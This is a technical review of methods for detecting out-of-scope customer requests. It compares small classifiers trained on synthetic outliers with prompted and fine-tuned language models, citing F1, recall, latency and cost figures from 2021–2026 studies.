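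## Small classifiers trained on synthetic outliers beside large language models, 2024–2026

A language model that can write synthetic outliers can also classify requests directly, without a developer having to train a classifier on them. The developer gives it the list of supported intents and asks which one a request expresses, or whether none fits. In 2024 the best language models did this more accurately than small classifiers but took seconds per request, so researchers kept improving the small classifiers and looked for ways to combine the two.

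### Removing keywords or replacing them with random strings

Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, compared seven language models with SetFit, a method that fine-tunes a sentence encoder on pairs of training sentences and then trains a small classifier on the encoder's vectors. They made outliers for SetFit by simple word substitution. They used a tool called KeyBERT to find the keywords in a training sentence, then deleted each keyword with probability one half and otherwise replaced it with a random string of five characters. "Looking for a gaming laptop" can become "looking for a" or "looking for a XYCVD QSDER". They added one altered sentence for every five originals, which came to only 30 for their smallest shopping dataset.

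The method does not filter its synthetic outliers, and a keyword does not necessarily indicate the class. In the made-up request "has my gaming laptop shipped yet", the keywords may well be "gaming" and "laptop", but without them the customer is still asking about a delivery.

The table gives results on six datasets of real customer requests, with recall for the out-of-scope requests only.

| Dataset | F1, no outliers | F1, altered sentences | Recall, no outliers | Recall, altered sentences |
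|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 0.632 | 0.672 | 0.563 | 0.681 |
| Curekart | 0.511 | 0.709 | 0.293 | 0.592 |
| PowerPlay11 | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.798 | 0.665 |
| ALC | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.594 | 0.844 |
| ADP | 0.617 | 0.625 | 0.022 | 0.154 |
| OADP | 0.462 | 0.459 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.658 | 0.378 | 0.489 |

More than half of the total rise in F1 comes from the dataset for Curekart, a shop for fitness supplements. On the other five datasets, F1 rose by an average of three points. Recall fell on PowerPlay11 even though F1 rose, so the classifier trained with altered sentences evidently rejected fewer requests there. Arora and colleagues tuned each system separately and reported its best result on the validation data, so some of these differences may come from the tuning.

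OADP is an unusually hard test, and the classifier caught none of its 56 outliers. The classifier learned from ADP's requests to a shopping assistant, but OADP's questions come from a forum and cover more kinds of product. Claude 3 Haiku caught two of the outliers, and Mistral Large, the best of the language models on this dataset, caught 15.

### What the random strings may teach

A classifier could learn to reject random strings such as "QSDER", which no customer types, instead of unfamiliar requests. This cue is easy to learn because, when a sentence has two keywords, three out of four edits leave at least one random string in it. A classifier that learned only this cue would catch no more real outliers than before. Recall rose on four datasets, so the classifiers probably learned something more useful as well, perhaps from the deletions. Arora and colleagues did not test deletion and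 random-string replacement separately.

Earlier experiments are inconclusive. On Jang and Lukasiewicz's short headlines, replacing words with random strings worked better than deleting them, but only for detecting outliers from entirely different datasets. Kim and colleagues replaced words with other real words.

The shortcut of treating unusual strings as signs of an outlier could do the most damage in a shop, where customers type product names such as "XPS 13". The classifier may reject a supported question because it contains a new model number. Testing on supported requests with unfamiliar product names would expose this problem, which overall accuracy could hide.

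### Sending only uncertain requests to a language model

Arora and colleagues gave the language models retrieved training examples similar to each request and a description of every intent, and asked them to reason before answering. Claude 3 Haiku reached an average F1 of 0.736, compared with 0.658 for SetFit with altered sentences, but its median delay was 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.03 for SetFit. SetFit's average recall in rejecting outliers was 0.489, which was higher than that of four of the seven language models but lower than Haiku's 0.601 and Mistral Large's 0.641.

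Arora and colleagues then combined the two in a system that runs SetFit several times on each request, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the runs disagree about the intent, the system sends the request to the language model. With ten runs and Haiku, average F1 was 0.696 and the average delay was 1.0 second, compared with 2.3 seconds when every request went to Haiku. Without OADP, the combination came within about two points of Haiku's F1.

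SetFit's ten passes take about 0.3 seconds in sequence, so running them in parallel would cut the delay further. Judging by the remaining 0.7 seconds, about 30% of requests appear to have reached Haiku.

This design can correct the small classifier's errors only when that classifier is unsure. If SetFit confidently accepts a near outlier, Haiku never receives it. Good synthetic outliers could help by making SetFit less confident about such requests. Arora and colleagues did not run the combined system with a SetFit model trained without the altered sentences, so their results don't show whether those sentences had this effect.

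Rejection is also harder for a language model when the list of intents is long or the intents are broad. In a controlled test built from 20 narrow shopping intents, adding intents and broadening them both hurt the language models' outlier detection more than SetFit's. Arora and colleagues therefore tried removing the "none" option. Mistral 7B had to choose an intent, and the program then compared the model's internal representation of the request with those of the training examples for that intent. Outlier recall on PowerPlay11 rose from 0.205 to 0.950, but accuracy on supported requests fell from 0.689 to 0.411.

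### Pairing a real request with the wrong intents

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) built a similar system in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, but fine-tuned its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reject requests. A small classifier first selects the three most likely intents for a request. If the request's vector differs too much from the patterns in the training data, the language model receives the request with descriptions of those three intents and either chooses one or answers "out of scope".

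The language model is trained on unaltered requests, each of which appears twice. One copy lists the classifier's three candidate intents, with the correct intent as the answer. The other lists three random incorrect intents, with "out of scope" as the answer. For example, "How much did I spend this week" might appear with "freeze card", "exchange rate" and "order cheques". None of these fits, so "out of scope" is the right label even though the assistant supports the request.

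This avoids broken grammar, strange words and the search for a class word. A label can still be wrong if intents overlap. For example, a request about a reminder list could be a false outlier when paired with an intent for to-do lists.

The random intents also make many of the pairs easy. In use, an unsupported request is paired with the three intents the classifier ranks closest, which are harder to rule out than three random ones. Choosing similar intents for training would make the pairs more realistic, but would probably produce more wrong labels.

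On requests to the company's own assistant, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 0.403 to 0.698 when every request went to the language model. Precision stayed at about 0.51, so nearly half of the requests the model rejected were in scope. On SOFMattress, Curekart and PowerPlay11, fine-tuning raised average F1 from 0.628 to 0.761, compared with 0.745 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.673 for SetFit with altered sentences. Fine-tuning also taught the model the intents, so the mismatched pairs account for only part of the improvement.

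Accuracy on supported requests fell from 0.806 to 0.743 on SOFMattress and from 0.599 to 0.547 on PowerPlay11. Zaera and colleagues found that such losses were more likely when the first classifier was weak. One probable reason is that a weak classifier often leaves the correct intent out of its three candidates. The language model has learned to answer "out of scope" when that happens, so the assistant rejects a request it supports.

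### Mixing the representations of two known classes

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made outliers without writing any text. They took the vectors $h_a$ and $h_b$ of two requests from different known classes and mixed them:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \theta h_a + (1-\theta)h_b$$

The weight $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a transfer request lies at (4, 0) and a bill payment at (0, 2). With $\theta$ at 0.5, the outlier lies at (2, 1), halfway between them.

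With $\theta$ at 0.95, the mix lies at (3.8, 0.1), very close to the transfer request. If every value of $\theta$ is equally likely, one mix in ten gives at least 95% of the weight to a single request and is therefore close to being a false outlier. A mix can also land in a third known class that lies between the other two.

Mixing vectors needs no class word and leaves no editing traces in the text. But people cannot read a mixed vector, so they cannot check it by hand, which is how OutFlip's 14 errors were found. The mixes also lie only between known classes, so they cannot represent requests farther from those classes. Zhan and colleagues therefore added questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as unrelated outliers.

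*DROID* gets its outliers from the same two sources. It feeds each request to two sentence encoders with fixed weights and trains a small network with a reject class on their combined output. It also rejects any request whose top probability is below 0.7. On CLINC150 with 25% of the intents known, its F1 for outliers was 98.59, compared with 90.27 for Zhan and colleagues' method. Since both methods make outliers in the same way, most of the gap probably comes from the encoders and the threshold.

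An experiment on Banking77 supports this. With a quarter of the intents known, raising the number of outliers of each kind from 100 to 500 increased F1 on known classes from 89.2 to 90.8 and F1 on outliers from 94.2 to 95.6. One of the encoders had been adapted to customer requests by training it to reconstruct corrupted sentences from CLINC150. With 500 outliers of each kind, replacing this encoder with a general version lowered F1 to 65.6 on known classes and 89.8 on outliers.

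Comparisons with other methods need caution. The softmax baseline has identical scores on CLINC150 and StackOverflow in all six columns, which is almost certainly a copying error. The tests on Banking77 and StackOverflow also include CLINC150's 1,200 outliers, and a classifier of programming questions should easily reject most of them.

Another experiment varied the number of training outliers of each kind from 10 to 1,000. F1 on outliers was already about 95% to 98% on CLINC150 and Banking77 with few training outliers. It improved with more on StackOverflow, and levelled off at a few hundred of each kind. Because the experiment increased both kinds together, it cannot support *DROID*'s conclusion that mixed vectors are often more valuable than large amounts of unrelated text.

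The earlier conference version, *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, tested up to 16,000 mixed vectors and up to 4,000 unrelated questions. About 500 of each worked best, and too many mixed vectors worsened performance on unrelated text in the validation data. Even many outliers from between the known classes evidently do not replace outliers from elsewhere.

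### Learning what typical text looks like

Another option is to train without outliers. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with a filter for unsafe prompts. The filter learns from about 40,000 ordinary prompts, drawn equally from three public collections of instructions for assistants, and treats any prompt that differs markedly from them as a possible threat.

Three sentence encoders each turn a prompt into a vector. For each encoder, the program computes four measures of how the new prompt relates to its neighbours, such as whether it is close to any ordinary prompts and, if so, how many. A statistical model fitted to these twelve numbers for ordinary text then scores new prompts. Two of the four measures also use the other prompts under test as neighbours, so a prompt's score can depend on which prompts the program tests with it.

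The method uses no synthetic outliers, so it avoids learning from false outliers or editing traces. But it assumes that unfamiliar text is unsafe and familiar text is safe, so it can flag a harmless but unusual prompt or miss an unsafe prompt in ordinary wording.

Ganguly and colleagues measure the share of safe prompts a filter flags when it catches 95% of unsafe ones. On OffensEval, a collection of social media posts, their method flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline. Perspective API, a commercial filter they also tested, had a lower rate than DuoGuard, at 51.7%. On another dataset, Civil Comments, Perspective API flagged 14.1% of safe prompts, fewer than the new method's 17.2%.

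These tests may also be too easy. The safe examples are instructions to an assistant, while many of the unsafe ones are social media posts, so the filter could succeed partly by detecting the difference in writing style. Results were much weaker on XSTest and BeaverTails, where one version of the method had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.61 and the other had 0.68 and 0.73.

When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred answers from a dataset of human judgments as safe text and rejected answers as unsafe text, every method they tested performed at about chance. Many pairs differed only slightly, and the text labeled safe contained profanity. The filter detected unsafe requests disguised as students' questions with an AUROC of 0.98, so a similar tone alone does not make it fail.

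Near outliers are a problem for other methods of this kind too. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tracks how a language model's internal features change from layer to layer and looks for patterns that are unusual for the supported domain. It reports that near outliers were much harder to detect than far ones because different intents shared many features. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* draws boundaries around several clusters of training requests and reports better results than its baselines. The method uses a small encoder, so it takes little compute to run.

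### Asking a language model directly in 2026

By 2026, even a small language model could detect most of CLINC150's outliers without training examples. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and let it answer "out of scope". They compared it with a RoBERTa classifier trained on CLINC150's labelled requests and real outliers.

| Measure | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
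|---|---|---|
| Outliers caught | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| F1 on outliers | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Accuracy on supported requests | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Median delay | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

The published scores imply that Haiku wrongly rejected about 158 of the 4,500 supported requests and RoBERTa about 11. Haiku caught 275 more of the 1,000 outliers, so the trade-off looks favourable on this test. But for an assistant with only 200 out-of-scope requests in every 10,000, Haiku would catch about 55 more outliers than RoBERTa and wrongly reject about 320 more supported requests.

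RoBERTa used only a reject class. Adding a confidence threshold would probably catch more outliers but also cause some false rejections. The comparison also included no synthetic outliers. It therefore does not show how close a well-designed small classifier could come to Haiku.

Small classifiers have a clearer disadvantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 of CLINC150's intents and tested it on the other 75. It scored zero because it had no labels for them, while Haiku reached 93.9% after receiving the new list. Synthetic outliers make such a change more work, because a sentence made as an outlier may belong to one of the new intents. The developer has to check or replace the old outliers as well as retrain the classifier.

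Small classifiers are still cheaper to run than large language models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimated that a million requests cost $7 to $11 with fine-tuned encoders and $463 to $2,702 with prompted language models. The comparison covered ordinary classification of reviews and news, where every text had a known label.

A language-model classifier in *Agentic Clustering* (2026) did better still on CLINC150's outliers, rejecting 891 of 1,000 while wrongly rejecting 96 of 4,500 supported requests. Some of the remaining errors come from mislabeled examples in the dataset. CLINC150 labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent, and labels three requests about a lost school report card as requests about lost bank cards. Other errors came from reading requests too literally, such as treating "sorry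 i missed that" as an apology when the customer wanted the assistant to repeat itself.

Since September 2026, developers have also been able to use typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) reports a test of 16 of these models on whether a customer intended to leave a company. The best six matched the best language model, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95, and cost at most one fourteenth as much. A typical decision took 0.26 to 0.60 seconds, far slower than RoBERTa.

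Recognising one intent with a yes-or-no question is easier than ruling out a long list of intents. Weisser and Lukassen cite a broader comparison by Rafe and Das (2026), in which a fine-tuned small classifier was the most accurate system when labelled data were available. With the error rate capped at 5%, the typed decision model Jev could decide only 53% of the intent requests automatically, leaving the rest for a person or another model.
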